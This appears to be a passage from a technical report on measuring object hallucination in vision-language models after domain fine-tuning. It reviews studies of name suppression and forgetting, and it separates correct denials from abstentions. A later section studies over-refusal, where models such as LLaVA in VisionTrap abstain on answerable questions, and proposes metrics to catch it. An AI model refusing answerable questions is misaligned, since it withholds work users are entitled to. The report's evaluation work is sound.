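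The lowest scores also raise doubts about the scoring. LLaVA-Med got none of the 250 false-premise questions right. Even with a 2% chance of success per question, random guessing would get at least one right more than 99% of the time. The model may have accepted every premise, or it may have written explanations where the scoring program expected the letter or text of an answer option. Cao and Peng don't describe how they converted free text into scores. The model's low accuracy on the ordinary questions would fit either explanation. Publishing the raw answers, or just the number of answers the program couldn't interpret, would show how much of the result comes from answer format.

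These questions also test more than object hallucination. A model that discusses a heart trace as if it were a pathology slide has failed to detect a mismatch, and one that accepts a false diagnosis may still have identified every structure in the image correctly. To compare in-domain and out-of-domain objects, medical evaluators would need questions about findings that appear in the training reports and findings that never do.

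### Before-and-after tests

Some studies do test the same model before and after fine-tuning, and they disagree about the direction of the change.

*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a VLM on the RefCOCO datasets with ordinary next-token training reduced its accuracy on POPE's popular questions below that of the base model. Adding a loss that ties words to image regions raised accuracy instead. RefCOCO contains short phrases that identify particular objects in COCO photographs. The standard version of POPE also uses COCO photographs, so unfamiliar objects are an unlikely cause of the decline. The change of task is a more likely cause, since a model trained only on phrases about objects that are present gets no practice at answering "no".

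In *CF-VLM* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning had the opposite effect. Qwen-VL gave fewer false "yes" answers on POPE after the researchers trained it on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million web images with captions. CC12M is too varied to count as a narrow domain, so this result is closer to the control with mixed captions than to the warehouse model. The two studies also emphasise different scores. False "yes" answers measure hallucination directly, but accuracy can also fall because a model misses more objects that are there.

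The training text can change the result even when the base model and the photographs stay the same. *Bridging the Visual Gap* (2024) adapts detailed captions to a VLM's existing knowledge before fine-tuning. PaliGemma models trained on these captions wrote fewer statements that contradicted the image, including in an experiment with 95,000 training pairs, and their captions remained descriptive. If training on captions full of details the model can't detect in the image leads it to guess, the effect of domain fine-tuning depends partly on who wrote the captions. In the warehouse, staff who describe the contents of closed boxes from memory could cause hallucinations that have little to do with the choice of objects.

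*Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) is a current example of a sound design. It compares Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct with a version of it fine-tuned on the PixMo caption collection. Alongside quality scores, it reports average caption length and the number of facts per 100 tokens, and it examines errors at different positions in the caption. An evaluator could adapt this design to this report's question by using the PixMo captions to sort objects into in-domain and out-of-domain groups and scoring each group separately.

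*MedHallTune* (2025) reports that models handle medical hallucinations better after fine-tuning on its data. That data specifically targets hallucination, so the result can't show how ordinary medical fine-tuning affects hallucination.

Research on driving has focused on the loss of general abilities. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on driving data erodes what a VLM learned in pre-training, and introduces a benchmark of 180,000 scenes to measure the loss. In *AutoMoT* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a VLM on two driving datasets and then gave it five general tests, which cover science questions, charts, counting, infographics and photographs taken by blind people. The effect varied widely between tasks, with the largest losses in higher-level reasoning.

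A model that reasons less well about charts may still answer correctly that there is no bicycle in the road, so these losses don't measure how often it hallucinates objects. Such a study already has both the original and the fine-tuned driving model. To compare the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain hallucination rates across the two models, it would need only a new set of questions, half about absent objects that the driving data names and half about absent objects that it never mentions.

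## Testing whether narrow training suppresses unfamiliar object names

A model's hallucination score can improve just because the model has stopped using an object's name. For example, a model that no longer writes the word "guitar" can't hallucinate a guitar in a caption. To check for this, the evaluator needs photographs that contain the unfamiliar object and more than one way of asking about it.

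### Four outcomes for an unfamiliar object

Suppose a guitar is leaning against a shelf in a warehouse, and the fine-tuning captions never mentioned guitars.

| Outcome | Example caption | Does CHAIR count an invented object? | Does coverage credit the guitar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name | "A guitar leaning against a shelf" | No | Yes |
| Vaguer name | "An instrument leaning against a shelf" | No, unless the list treats "instrument" as a separate object | Only if the synonym list merges the two words |
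| Substituted name | "A hand truck leaning against a shelf" | Yes, unless a real hand truck is also in the photograph | No |
| Omission | "A shelf against a wall" | No | No |

The substitution is the only one of the three failures that CHAIR usually catches, and it can miss that one too. POPE's questions about absent objects could also expose the substitution, but only if one of them asks about a hand truck.

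A single model can produce several of these outcomes. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5 on data from which they had removed certain objects, then asked it to describe pictures of those objects. It described a pizza more vaguely, as a large, round pie with a crust, substituted a colourful kite for an umbrella, and named a toothbrush correctly.

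Vaguer names need a score of their own. He, Geng and Peng (2026), in *Fine-R1*, a study of how to train VLMs to name bird species, car models and similar categories, use one based on text embeddings:

$$S = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{Sim}(c, c^*) - \text{Sim}(\hat{c}, c^*)}{1 - \text{Sim}(\hat{c}, c^*)}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the model's answer, $c^*$ is the exact name and $\hat{c}$ is the broad category. For the guitar, "instrument" scores 0 and "guitar" scores 1. If the similarity to "guitar" is 0.6 for "instrument" and 0.8 for "string instrument" (invented figures), "string instrument" scores 0.5. But the wrong answer "violin" might have a similarity of 0.85 and score 0.63. A person or a language model should therefore sort the answers into the four outcomes before using the score to grade the vaguer names.

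### Separating suppression from forgetting

The evaluator gives the base model and the fine-tuned model the same photographs and probes each object in four ways.

1. **Free caption.** The model describes the photograph, and the evaluator records which of the four outcomes occurs.
2. **Direct question.** The model answers "Is there a guitar in the picture?" for photographs with and without guitars. The photographs without guitars expose a model that always answers "yes".
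3. **Choice among names.** The model picks from a short list, such as guitar, hand truck, umbrella and ladder. The list should include any name that the model substituted in its captions, and the order should vary. With four options, guessing gives 25%.
4. **Probability of the correct name.** The evaluator supplies the start of an answer, "The object leaning against the shelf is a", and reads off the probability that the model assigns to "guitar". For a name of several tokens, this is the product of the tokens' probabilities.

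A low probability alone can't separate suppression from forgetting, because fine-tuning on other names lowers it in both cases. What matters is whether the probability still depends on the photograph. For two unfamiliar objects $a$ and $b$, with photographs $I_a$ and $I_b$, one can compute

$$s = \log\frac{p(a \mid I_a)}{p(b \mid I_a)} - \log\frac{p(a \mid I_b)}{p(b \mid I_b)}$$

The score $s$ measures how much more the model favours "samovar" over "guitar" when the photograph shows a samovar than when it shows a guitar. Suppose that for the samovar photograph, the base model gives "samovar" a probability of 0.40 and "guitar" 0.001, and for the guitar photograph, it gives "samovar" 0.001 and "guitar" 0.50. Then $s$ is about 12.2. If fine-tuning makes all four probabilities a hundred times smaller, neither name will appear in captions, but $s$ will still be 12.2. If the photographs no longer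 affect the choice between the two names, $s$ will be zero. Samovars and guitars look very different, so the evaluator should also pair objects that are easy to confuse, such as a guitar and a violin.

Comparing the two models then gives one of several patterns:

| Result after fine-tuning | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Captions lose the name, but the other three probes hold up | Name suppression |
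| Captions lose the name and the model answers "no" more often, but choices and $s$ hold up | Name suppression and a general shift towards "no" |
| Captions and all direct answers get worse, but $s$ holds up | The model still distinguishes the objects but no longer handles the questions |
| All four probes get worse and $s$ approaches zero | Forgetting |
| The base model had already failed all four probes | The base model never learned to name the object |

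In-domain objects, such as pallets, provide a control. If the fine-tuned model also fails multiple-choice questions about them, the question format is probably the problem. Many results will fall between these patterns. If $s$ drops from 12 to 5, for instance, reporting the size of the drop is more informative than assigning the result to one pattern.

The last row of the table matters because a VLM can fail to name an object even when its image encoder and language model have each learned it separately. In Gideoni and colleagues' experiment, the image encoder had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, including the removed objects, and the language model had learned the words, but the training that joined them never paired pictures of those objects with their names. The resulting model named the removed objects in 21.5% of pictures, compared with 87.3% for a model trained on the full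 data. Without a test of the base model, an evaluator could mistake this failure for forgetting. The scoring was also strict, counting only the exact name, so "round pie" was marked wrong.

### Specific names after fine-tuning on COCO

The best-known evidence for suppression comes from captioners that learned many specific names in pre-training and were then fine-tuned on COCO, whose captions almost never use them. *Beyond Generic* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowCap, a test with 1,424 photographs of 240 things: 89 landmarks, 71 brands, 35 foods and 45 film characters. More than 96% of the names occur over 50 times in the CC12M web captions, so a pre-trained model had a fair chance of learning them. The main measure is the share of captions for 1,000 test photographs that contain a valid specific name.

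| Model | Before COCO fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with K-Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFA | 43.8% | 34.0% | 54.5% |
| BLIP | 32.7% | 21.9% | 50.3% |
| GIT | 34.6% | 55.6% | 68.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered OFA's and BLIP's object-naming scores by about ten points each. (The paper's text gives BLIP's starting figure as 34.6%, but its table lists that figure for GIT.) The captions also became more fluent. OFA's CIDEr on KnowCap rose from 50.0 to 78.7, so an evaluator who checked only the caption score would have missed the decline in naming.

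GIT gained 21 points instead. Cheng and colleagues think this is because its captions were very short before fine-tuning and left little room for object names it had already learned. If they are right, GIT's "before" figure measures caption style more than learned names. The same could be true to a lesser degree of the other two models, which is a good reason to use more than one probe.

#### How K-Replay works

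Cheng and colleagues developed K-Replay to keep specific names in use. It trains the model on COCO and a small replay set at the same time. The replay set has 5,000 images from the pre-training data, chosen because their web text contains one of 120 names. K-Replay keeps that name and discards the rest of the web text, which is noisy.

For COCO images the loss is the usual cross-entropy, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}$. For a replay image $x$, the model first writes its own caption. K-Replay then adds up the probability that the model gave to each token $w_i$ of the name at every position in that caption:

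$$P(w_i) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(w_i \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The loss for the name uses this total:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{know}} = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(P(w_i)\big) + \sum_i \big(1 - P(w_i)\big)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The first sum rewards the model for using the name anywhere in the caption, and the second discourages repetition. For a single token, the loss is lowest when $P$ is about 1.12, or roughly one mention.

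Rewarding names could lead the model to invent them, so K-Replay adds a third term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{kd}}$. This penalises differences between the model's word probabilities on replay images and those of a copy that went through ordinary COCO fine-tuning. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} + \lambda_{\text{know}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{know}} + \lambda_{\text{kd}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{kd}}$$

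where the two $\lambda$ values set the weight of each added term. The loss for the name does most of the work. When Cheng and colleagues replaced it with ordinary training on the web captions, OFA used specific names in 33.6% of its captions, no more than after plain fine-tuning. A replay set of just 120 images, one per name, still helped. So did 5,000 images of only 20 different names, but with 10 names the benefit dropped sharply.

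#### Why the recovery suggests suppression

Half of the 240 names never appear in the replay images, and K-Replay increased their use too. On the 520 test photographs for these names, OFA rose from 33.7% to 52.9%, BLIP from 25.6% to 47.9% and GIT from 59.2% to 68.8%. OFA's gain of 19 points is nearly as large as its gain of about 22 points on the replayed names. A model can't learn what the Taj Mahal looks like from pictures of other landmarks, so it must have kept this knowledge from pre-training. Cheng and colleagues conclude that COCO fine-tuning inhibits names that the model has retained.

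That conclusion goes slightly further than the experiment. K-Replay starts from the pre-trained model, not from one that has already lost the names, and trains on COCO and the replay images together. The result therefore shows that the pre-trained model had learned more names than its captions contained, and that fine-tuning need not remove them. It doesn't show whether ordinary fine-tuning suppressed the names or erased them. A better test would be to train an ordinarily fine-tuned OFA briefly on the replay images. If it then named the Taj Mahal even though the replay images did not include it, that would be very strong evidence of suppression. Having the same model choose among names would take even less work.

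Two other results support suppression but do not prove it. After ordinary fine-tuning, OFA was no more likely to use names that were frequent in pre-training than rare ones, although a model that had learned the frequent names better would be expected to use them more. With K-Replay, the frequent names appeared more often in its captions, as expected if OFA had already learned them and ordinary fine-tuning had suppressed their use.

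Cheng and colleagues also tried four methods that limit how far the weights move when fine-tuning OFA, but these did little to help. The share of captions with a specific name ranged from 30.4% to 37.2%, compared with 34.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. If large changes to the weights were destroying knowledge, restricting those changes should have preserved more of it. Small changes, which these methods still allow, can be enough to shift which words the model prefers.

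The choice of names limits what this test can show about ordinary objects. "Eiffel Tower" and "Batman" are proper names, which COCO's annotators avoided as a matter of style, so a model can learn from COCO alone to avoid proper names in general. It would not learn to avoid words like "guitar" and "umbrella" this way. Foods like sushi and tacos are closer to ordinary objects, and K-Replay produced relatively few correct names for those. The measure also counts valid names but not false ones. OFA's CIDEr on COCO barely changed with K-Replay (138.1 compared with 139.3), so the model was probably not adding brand names to captions of ordinary photographs, but a count of invented names would have measured this directly.

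#### A smaller drop in the follow-up

AlJunaid and Behzad (2025) repeated the OFA comparison in *Beam-Guided Knowledge Replay for Knowledge-Rich Image Captioning using Vision-Language Model* and found much less suppression. The share of captions with a specific name fell from 39.8% to 38.5% after COCO fine-tuning, and from 39.2% to 39.0% for names outside the replay set. The 1.3-point drop is 13 captions in 1,000 and could easily be chance.

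The two studies also disagree about how well the fine-tuned OFA captions KnowCap photographs. Its CIDEr on COCO was similar in both, at 139.3 in the original study and 134.6 in the follow-up, but its CIDEr on the same KnowCap photographs was 78.7 in the original and only 41.7 in the follow-up. The set-up or the scoring therefore probably differed. Until somebody finds the reason, the size of the effect in OFA is uncertain.

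K-Replay helped in both studies. AlJunaid and Behzad's version reached 50.4%, then 54.2% with a schedule that gradually changes the learning rate. It reached 63.3% when the model also wrote its practice captions using beam search, which tracks several candidate captions at once. Adding attention layers to the encoder lowered this to 58.9%. For names outside the replay set, the best result was 57.7%, which is 19 points above ordinary fine-tuning. Replayed names gained about 31 points, so by this stage a good part of the improvement came from direct practice with particular names.

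### "The airplane is 8"

Training length and which weights are trained can both determine whether a model still uses an object's name after fine-tuning. In *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested both by fine-tuning LLaVA separately on four image classification datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of thing), and miniImagenet (100 classes that are more detailed). The training answers all had the form "The object is a(n) airplane."

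They then tested each version on all four datasets with a question that listed the permitted labels, so this is the third probe above, a choice among names. GPT-3.5 judged the answers. When shown a picture of an airplane, a model fine-tuned on digits answered, "The airplane is 8."

The table shows accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA on data it was not fine-tuned on. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The image encoder stayed frozen throughout.

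| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Weights trained | Before | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Connecting layer | 56.7% | 64.5% | 52.3% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Connecting layer and LoRA | 56.7% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Connecting layer | 34.5% | 47.3% | 40.8% | 36.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Connecting layer and LoRA | 34.5% | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% |
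| miniImagenet | CIFAR-10 | Connecting layer | 56.7% | 49.5% | 45.0% | 39.0% |
| miniImagenet | CIFAR-10 | Connecting layer and LoRA | 56.7% | 8.0% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| Digits | CIFAR-10 | Connecting layer | 56.7% | 9.2% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Digits | CIFAR-10 | Connecting layer and LoRA | 56.7% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 7.0% |

Training only the connecting layer on photographs from one CIFAR dataset improved accuracy on the other at first. Zhai and colleagues think a little training improves the match between image features and words in general. The gain shrank with more epochs, and for the model trained on CIFAR-100 it turned into a large loss. With LoRA, which also changes the language model, almost all the damage came in the first epoch. The developer of the warehouse model should therefore save a copy after each epoch, or more often with LoRA, and run the naming test on every copy.

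These scores combine several kinds of failure. Zhai and colleagues rescored the answers by choosing the permitted label whose text embedding was closest to the model's output. For the digit-trained model in which only the connecting layer was trained, this raised the CIFAR-10 score from 9.3% to 80.9%, above the original LLaVA's 68.1% under the same scoring. The LoRA version rose from 7.0% to 62.0%. An answer of just "8" would not distinguish an airplane from a frog, so most of these answers probably contained the right name. The model had kept the word "airplane" and added a digit to it because every training answer ended in one.

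Rescoring is less helpful for the models trained on photographs. It raised the CIFAR-10 score of the LoRA model trained on CIFAR-100 from 2.5% to 41.1%, but rescoring picks the nearest permitted label even when the answer names something else. An answer of "aircraft carrier" might count as "airplane" or "ship", though the model used neither word.

What the models actually wrote shows a mixture of substitution and vaguer naming. After one epoch of LoRA training on miniImagenet, LLaVA called a cat a "black-footed ferret" and a frog a "rhinoceros beetle", although the question listed "cat" and "frog" as options. The version with only the connecting layer trained named both correctly. In another test, Zhai and colleagues trained LLaVA on CIFAR-10 with LoRA for three epochs and showed it miniImagenet pictures:

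| Picture | Most frequent answers | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tibetan mastiff | dog 98%, horse 2% | Vaguer name |
| African hunting dog | dog 62%, deer 24%, bird 6% | Vaguer name, often a substitution |
| Aircraft carrier | ship 75%, airplane 25% | Vaguer name, sometimes a substitution |
| Arctic fox | dog 74%, cat 18%, deer 4% | Substitution |

The answers depend on what the objects look like, so visual information still reaches the language model. This doesn't show that the model still knows what an Arctic fox is. The published examples are also a selection, and the labels make the outcomes harder to judge, because Zhai and colleagues were unsure whether "dog" should count as correct for an African hunting dog.

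The study asked models to choose from a list, the probe most likely to detect surviving knowledge, but a model that ignores the list will fail even if it knows the object's name. Reading the probability of each listed name directly would avoid this. The in-domain scores all exceeded 77% after one to three epochs, except for the connecting-layer models trained on CIFAR-100 and miniImagenet, which started lower. These scores include some memorisation because Zhai and colleagues tested on a random 20% of the training images. The out-of-domain scores in the table above don't have this problem.

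Zhai and colleagues also trained an encoder directly by fine-tuning CLIP, a model that labels an image by comparing its embedding with those of candidate names. After five epochs on digits, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 had fallen from 95.4% to 11.8%, about what guessing would give. CLIP writes no text, so answer format can't explain the loss, which looks much more like forgetting. Leaving the warehouse model's encoder frozen avoids this particular risk.

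### Minority collapse

Zhai and colleagues connect these losses to minority collapse, a mathematical result about classifiers trained on unbalanced data. The last layer of a classifier has a weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$. Given an image with feature vector $h$, the classifier computes

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot h)}$$

When the image belongs to another class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $w_k$ is $p_k h$, so training pushes $w_k$ away from $h$. Only images of class $k$ pull $w_k$ towards their own features. If the training data has no such images, training only pushes $w_k$ away from the features of other classes, and the same happens to the weight vectors of all the other missing classes. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, then gradually removes the remaining differences between these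 vectors.

The theorem concerns the limiting case. If each common class has $n_a$ examples and each rare class has $n_b$, then for any two rare classes $k$ and $k'$,

$$\lim_{n_a/n_b \to \infty} (w_k - w_{k'}) = 0$$

Once the two vectors are equal, the classifier gives both classes the same probability for every image, even if the classes' features are still completely different.

Fine-tuning on only some classes makes the ratio infinite. Zhai and colleagues tested this case by training ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on half the classes in each of four datasets for 100 epochs and then on the other half for another 100. Its accuracy on the first half quickly dropped to zero on all four, even for images it had trained on.

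A VLM also chooses among classes when it generates text, with each token in its vocabulary acting as a class. Zhai and colleagues argue that names missing from the fine-tuning text should therefore collapse in the same way. The analogy is useful, but there are good reasons not to take it literally.

The theorem describes the end point of training in a simplified model, and a few epochs of fine-tuning may stop far short of it. Names also share tokens with other words, so the tokens in "guitar" may not be truly missing classes even if the word never occurs in the captions. Because the language model's output weights were frozen in the runs that trained only the connecting layer, the vectors for "airplane" and "frog" could not have moved towards each other. Accuracy still fell to 9% in those runs, so the change must have been in $h$, the state that the language model computes from the image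 and the question.

The captioning results are another reason to doubt full collapse. COCO captions contain almost no specific names, but OFA still used such names in 34% of its KnowCap captions after fine-tuning. Full collapse would have made "Eiffel Tower" and "White House" interchangeable. An evaluator can check for this with $s$, which should be close to zero for every pair of out-of-domain names if they have collapsed.

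### Supervised and reinforcement training on newer models

All the models discussed so far date from 2023 or earlier, except the one built specially for Gideoni and colleagues' study. Evidence on newer VLMs comes mostly from comparisons between supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed target answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers the model generates. The CIDEr round for the COCO captioners also used reinforcement learning.

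He et al. ran the closest test to the warehouse question. They used six datasets, covering birds, cars, dogs, flowers, pets and aircraft. In each, they randomly chose 60% of the categories for training, with four images per category, and left the other 40% unseen. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general VLM from 2025, had to choose the right name from a list.

| Training | Seen categories | Unseen categories |
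|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 71.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.4% | 65.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 80.9% | 71.4% |
| Fine-R1 | 89.0% | 81.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the model's score by four points on the names it was trained on and lowered it by six on the others. Reinforcement learning without reasoning produced almost as large a gain and a drop of only half a point. Because the model chose from a list of names, the six-point drop can't be just a change in caption style. It was still far smaller than any drop in the LLaVA experiments with LoRA, perhaps because the training set was small and the model was much stronger to begin with.

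Fine-R1 improved on both groups. Its training starts with supervised fine-tuning on 404 written-out examples of reasoning, in which a larger model describes the image, lists candidate names and compares them. Reinforcement learning follows. The result shows that supervised training doesn't have to suppress unfamiliar names, but the candidate lists may include some of the unseen categories, and this report counts any name in the training text as in-domain. Searching the 404 examples would show how many of the unseen names were absent from them.

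Several studies of other tasks also found that reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's existing abilities than supervised fine-tuning does. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) trained a VLM to navigate streets in New York and tested it in cities around the world. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 16.7% to 77.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 11.1%. In *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models* (2025), longer supervised training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B kept improving in-domain results while out-of-domain results declined, much as with LLaVA's connecting layer. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on one task after another and found that reinforcement learning maintained high performance on the earlier ones. None of these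 studies tested how models name objects in captions. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) is closer because it trains on 100 ImageNet classes, but it accepts only exact matches with the label, so calling a Tibetan mastiff a "dog" is scored the same as calling it a "ship".

The training text may explain more of the difference than the training method. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning also forgot less when it used answers of the kind produced during reinforcement learning. The model already assigned those answers fairly high probability, so training on them disturbs less of its prior knowledge. In the samovar example from the start of the report, captions by human annotators can force the model to replace "samovar" with "container", but correct captions generated by the model itself would mostly keep its own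 vocabulary. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee that unfamiliar names survive, since a reward that accepts only the warehouse's 60 object names would probably suppress "guitar" too.

He and colleagues also tested whether training had changed the model's internal representations. They trained a linear classifier to identify bird species from the image features in the last layer of the language model. Its accuracy was almost the same with the original model's features (84.3%) as with Fine-R1's (85.0%). A second check, on whether the model represents species of the same genus as more alike, also found little change. Yet Fine-R1 chose the right name for unseen categories about ten points more often, so the original model evidently had visual information that it wasn't using to pick names. He and colleagues report these checks for Fine-R1 and the original model, but not for the supervised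 version that lost six points. If that version's features still identified the species equally well, the lost names would reflect a failure to use visual information the model still had, and a developer could hope to recover them without new pictures.

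## Telling useful caution from refusal and failure to answer

A model can have a low hallucination rate because it recognises objects or because it fails to answer. An evaluator can tell which only by labelling the outputs without hallucinations as carefully as those with them.

### Five ways to avoid a hallucination

Suppose the evaluator asks the warehouse model, "Is there a guitar in the picture?" At least five behaviours keep the count of false "yes" answers low.

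| Behaviour | Example | Rule for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct denial | "No, there is no guitar." | Annotators found no guitar, and the model usually answers "yes" when there is one |
| Warranted abstention | "It's too dark to tell." | Annotators can't tell either, or the model answers no better than chance when the prompt forbids abstaining |
| Over-refusal | "I can't tell", for a clear picture | The model answers correctly when the prompt forbids abstaining |
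| Habitual "no" | "No." | The model answers "no" about equally often with and without a guitar |
| Empty or off-format output | A blank, or "Pallet." | The output contains no answer and no abstention |

A correct denial and a habitual "no" can look identical in a single answer, so the evaluator needs many photographs to tell them apart. If the model answers "no" for 97% of the photographs without a guitar and 95% of those with one, its answer barely depends on whether a guitar is present. The same pattern for every object suggests a habit of answering "no". If the pattern occurs only for guitars, the model may have forgotten them, and the four probes for name suppression can help determine whether it has.

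Testing for over-refusal requires a second question about the same photograph, with a prompt that allows only "yes" or "no". One correct answer could be luck. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) use a more thorough check for a text-only model. They put each question into ten prompts with different worked examples, collect one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt, and class the fact as unknown if all 170 answers are wrong. That rule wouldn't work for yes-or-no questions, because random guessing would almost certainly produce at least one correct answer. The warehouse evaluator could instead require correct answers to at least nine of ten wordings of the question. If the model still refuses, the evaluator can compare the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the first word.

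A person should read at least a sample of the off-format outputs. "There are only boxes here" means there is no guitar, but strict matching would reject it for lacking the word "no", as it rejected full sentences in NOPE. Blank and truncated outputs often come from a token limit or a loading error, so the evaluator should rerun them first and count any that remain as unanswered. These belong in a separate column from abstentions because a new prompt may fix them, while over-refusal may need new training.

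Questions with a false premise are a borderline case. If a picture contains no guitar and the question is "What colour is the guitar?", the best answer is that there isn't one. "I can't tell" avoids a hallucination but leaves open whether there is a guitar. This answer is an over-refusal if the model correctly says "no" when asked directly whether the picture contains a guitar.

### A test that refusing cannot pass

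*VisionTrap* (2025) shows why a test needs answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones. It tested LLaVA, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash on questions that could not be answered from their images, and LLaVA did best, marking 96.7% as unanswerable. But LLaVA also marked almost all of the answerable questions as unanswerable, although the prompt told it to do so only when appropriate.

The warehouse test needs three kinds of photograph for each group of objects:

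| Evidence | In-domain example | Out-of-domain example | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object clearly present | A forklift in an aisle | A guitar against a shelf | "Yes" |
| Object clearly absent | An aisle with only boxes | The same aisle | "No" |
| Nobody could tell | A large shape under a tarpaulin | A closed guitar case | "I can't tell" |

The first row catches models that habitually answer "no", and the second catches those that habitually answer "yes". A model that always abstains fails both rows, and one that always guesses fails the third. Results for in-domain and out-of-domain objects should be kept separate, since a model might answer normally about forklifts but refuse every question about guitars.

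Some benchmarks pair each solvable question with an unsolvable one. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of abstention in VLMs, uses one called MM-UPD. In one part of it, the unsolvable question is missing the correct option, and in another, the question doesn't fit the image. Its dual accuracy metric credits a pair only if the model answers the solvable question correctly and abstains on the unsolvable one. A model that always answers or always abstains therefore scores zero. A model that gets 90% right on each side separately has a dual accuracy between 80% and 90%, depending on how many of its mistakes fall in the same pairs.

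"Unanswerable" also means different things in different benchmarks. UNK-VQA, which *Dr. No* uses, makes some questions unanswerable by replacing a noun, so the question may ask about something that isn't there. The model has to choose an option labelled "Unanswerable". In an object-hallucination test, clearly saying that the object is absent would be the better response, and the scoring should distinguish it from "I can't tell".

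Models can also learn to abstain for the wrong reason. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) trained a small classifier to identify unanswerable questions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's image features alone. On TUBench, where the unanswerable items include tables with blanked-out cells, the classifier was right more than 99% of the time. A VLM could pass that test by detecting blank cells. The study's own benchmark, VAD-R, uses unedited photographs for this reason. In the warehouse, the evaluator can ask two questions about one photograph, such as whether there is a forklift, which is plainly visible, and whether the closed case contains a guitar, which the photograph can't show. Because both questions use the same photograph, a model can't use image quality to decide when to abstain.

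Both models should have the same option to abstain. A prompt that offers "I can't tell" will usually produce more abstentions than one that doesn't, so it makes sense to run the test with both prompts and report both results.

### Answer rate, errors and what a mistake costs

For the clear photographs, let $N$ be the number of questions, $R$ the number of right answers and $W$ the number of wrong ones. The rest are abstentions and unusable outputs.

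$$\text{Answer rate} = \frac{R+W}{N} \qquad \text{Error among answered} = \frac{W}{R+W}$$

$$\text{Over-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{abstentions on questions the model could answer}}{\text{all questions the model could answer}}$$

Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, call the first two "coverage" and "risk". Their coverage counts questions, so it is different from the coverage of objects in a caption. They combine the two in a score called Effective Reliability, which gives one point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention and minus $c$ points for a wrong answer. When every answer is either right or wrong, it is

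$$\Phi_c = \frac{R - cW}{N}$$

The penalty $c$ is the number of right answers needed to offset one mistake. A model with a probability $p$ of being right gains by answering only if $p - c(1-p) > 0$, which means $p > c/(1+c)$. This threshold is 50% when $c = 1$, 91% when $c = 10$, and 99% when $c = 100$.

Suppose the developer trains a second warehouse model and adds many questions with the answer "I can't tell" to its training data. The evaluator asks this cautious model and the base model 1,000 questions about whether an out-of-domain object appears in a clear photograph. The object is present for half of the questions and absent for the other half. The results are invented.

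| | Base model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Object present: "yes" / "no" / "can't tell" | 450 / 40 / 10 | 150 / 10 / 340 |
| Object absent: "yes" / "no" / "can't tell" | 60 / 430 / 10 | 10 / 190 / 300 |
| "Yes" to absent objects | 12% | 2% |
| Answer rate | 98% | 36% |
| Error among answered | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| Score at $c = 1$ | 78% | 32% |
| Score at $c = 5$ | 38% | 24% |
| Score at $c = 10$ | −12% | 14% |
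| Score at $c = 20$ | −112% | −6% |

The cautious model has one sixth of the base model's hallucination rate, but it gives only 340 right answers, compared with the base model's 880. Much of its advantage comes from not answering questions. Among the questions about absent objects that each model answered, the rates are 5% for the cautious model and 12.2% for the base model, a much smaller difference.

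The base model is more useful until the penalty for a mistake reaches 6.75. Between 6.75 and 17, the cautious model is better. Above 17, both scores are negative, so using neither model would be better than acting on every answer. Somebody looking for a lost umbrella might set the penalty at 1, because a mistake means a short walk. Somebody checking that an aisle is clear before a heavy door closes would set it far higher. They would also need separate penalties for the two kinds of error, because they would care more about a missed bicycle than an invented one.

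To estimate over-refusal, the evaluator repeats the cautious model's 640 unanswered questions with a prompt that forbids abstaining. In this example, the model gets 520 right and 120 wrong. If the errors come from coin-flip guesses, about 120 of the right answers were also guesses, which leaves 400 questions the model could answer. The same correction reduces its original 340 right answers to 320. The over-refusal rate, the share of questions the model could answer but didn't, is then $400/(400+320)$, or 56%. This correction works only for yes-or-no questions, and only if guesses are right half the time.

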